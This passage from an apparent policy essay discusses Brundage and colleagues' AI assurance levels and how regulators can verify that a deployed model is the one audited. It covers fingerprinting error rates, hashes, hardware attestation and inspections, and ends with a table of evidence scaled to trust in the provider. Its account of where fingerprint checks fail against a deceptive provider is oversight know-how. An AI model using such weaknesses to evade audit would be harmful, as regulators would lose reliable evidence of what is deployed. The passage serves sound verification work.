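| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | They use hardware attestation and test the verification system itself | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

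The dates for the upper three levels depend on substantial investment, and Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

AAL-2 depends on "statistical signatures", which are fingerprints, and the same paper considers fingerprinting immature. It lists fingerprinting among its research priorities because the technique's limits "need to be more rigorously understood", and adds that little research exists on detecting changes to system prompts, filters or serving software. FLIPS has since provided error rates for system prompts and quantization, but they are too high for a fingerprint alone to establish whether a deployed model has changed.

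This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because auditors at AAL-2 assume the company is not actively deceiving them. Fingerprints suit that assumption, as the licence-plate argument suggests. But an AAL-2 report on a dangerous model should state the assumption next to its conclusion, since a reader might otherwise mistake a statistical match for proof. AAL-3 could expose most concealment, but only AAL-4 is meant to hold up against a company that uses every opportunity to cheat.

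A regulator can ask for better evidence of identity without waiting for AAL-4. Hashes are available now, and attestation is fast enough for models that fit on one server. The regulator can choose among the methods based on how much it trusts the provider and how much harm a mistake could do.

| Trust in the provider | Evidence needed | What the regulator still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The provider is honest and reports its changes | A dated change log and occasional outside tests | The provider's records |
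| The provider is honest but may make mistakes or miss changes | Regular change detection, fingerprints for new hosts, and repeats of the audit's safety tests | That the tester gets the same service as the public |
| The provider might cut corners if nobody checked | All of the above, plus hashes of every layer, recomputed samples and unannounced inspections | The inspectors and the completeness of the logs |
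| The provider might deceive the regulator, and a mistake could cause grave harm | Attestation of the weights, prompts, filters and routing, tied to the evaluation record, plus inspections | A chip maker independent of the provider |
| The parties trust neither the provider nor any single chip maker, as might happen between rival states | Attestation on several makers' hardware, inspectors from each side and, once practical, zero-knowledge proofs | That the chip makers are not all compromised; no one can yet provide this evidence for a leading model |
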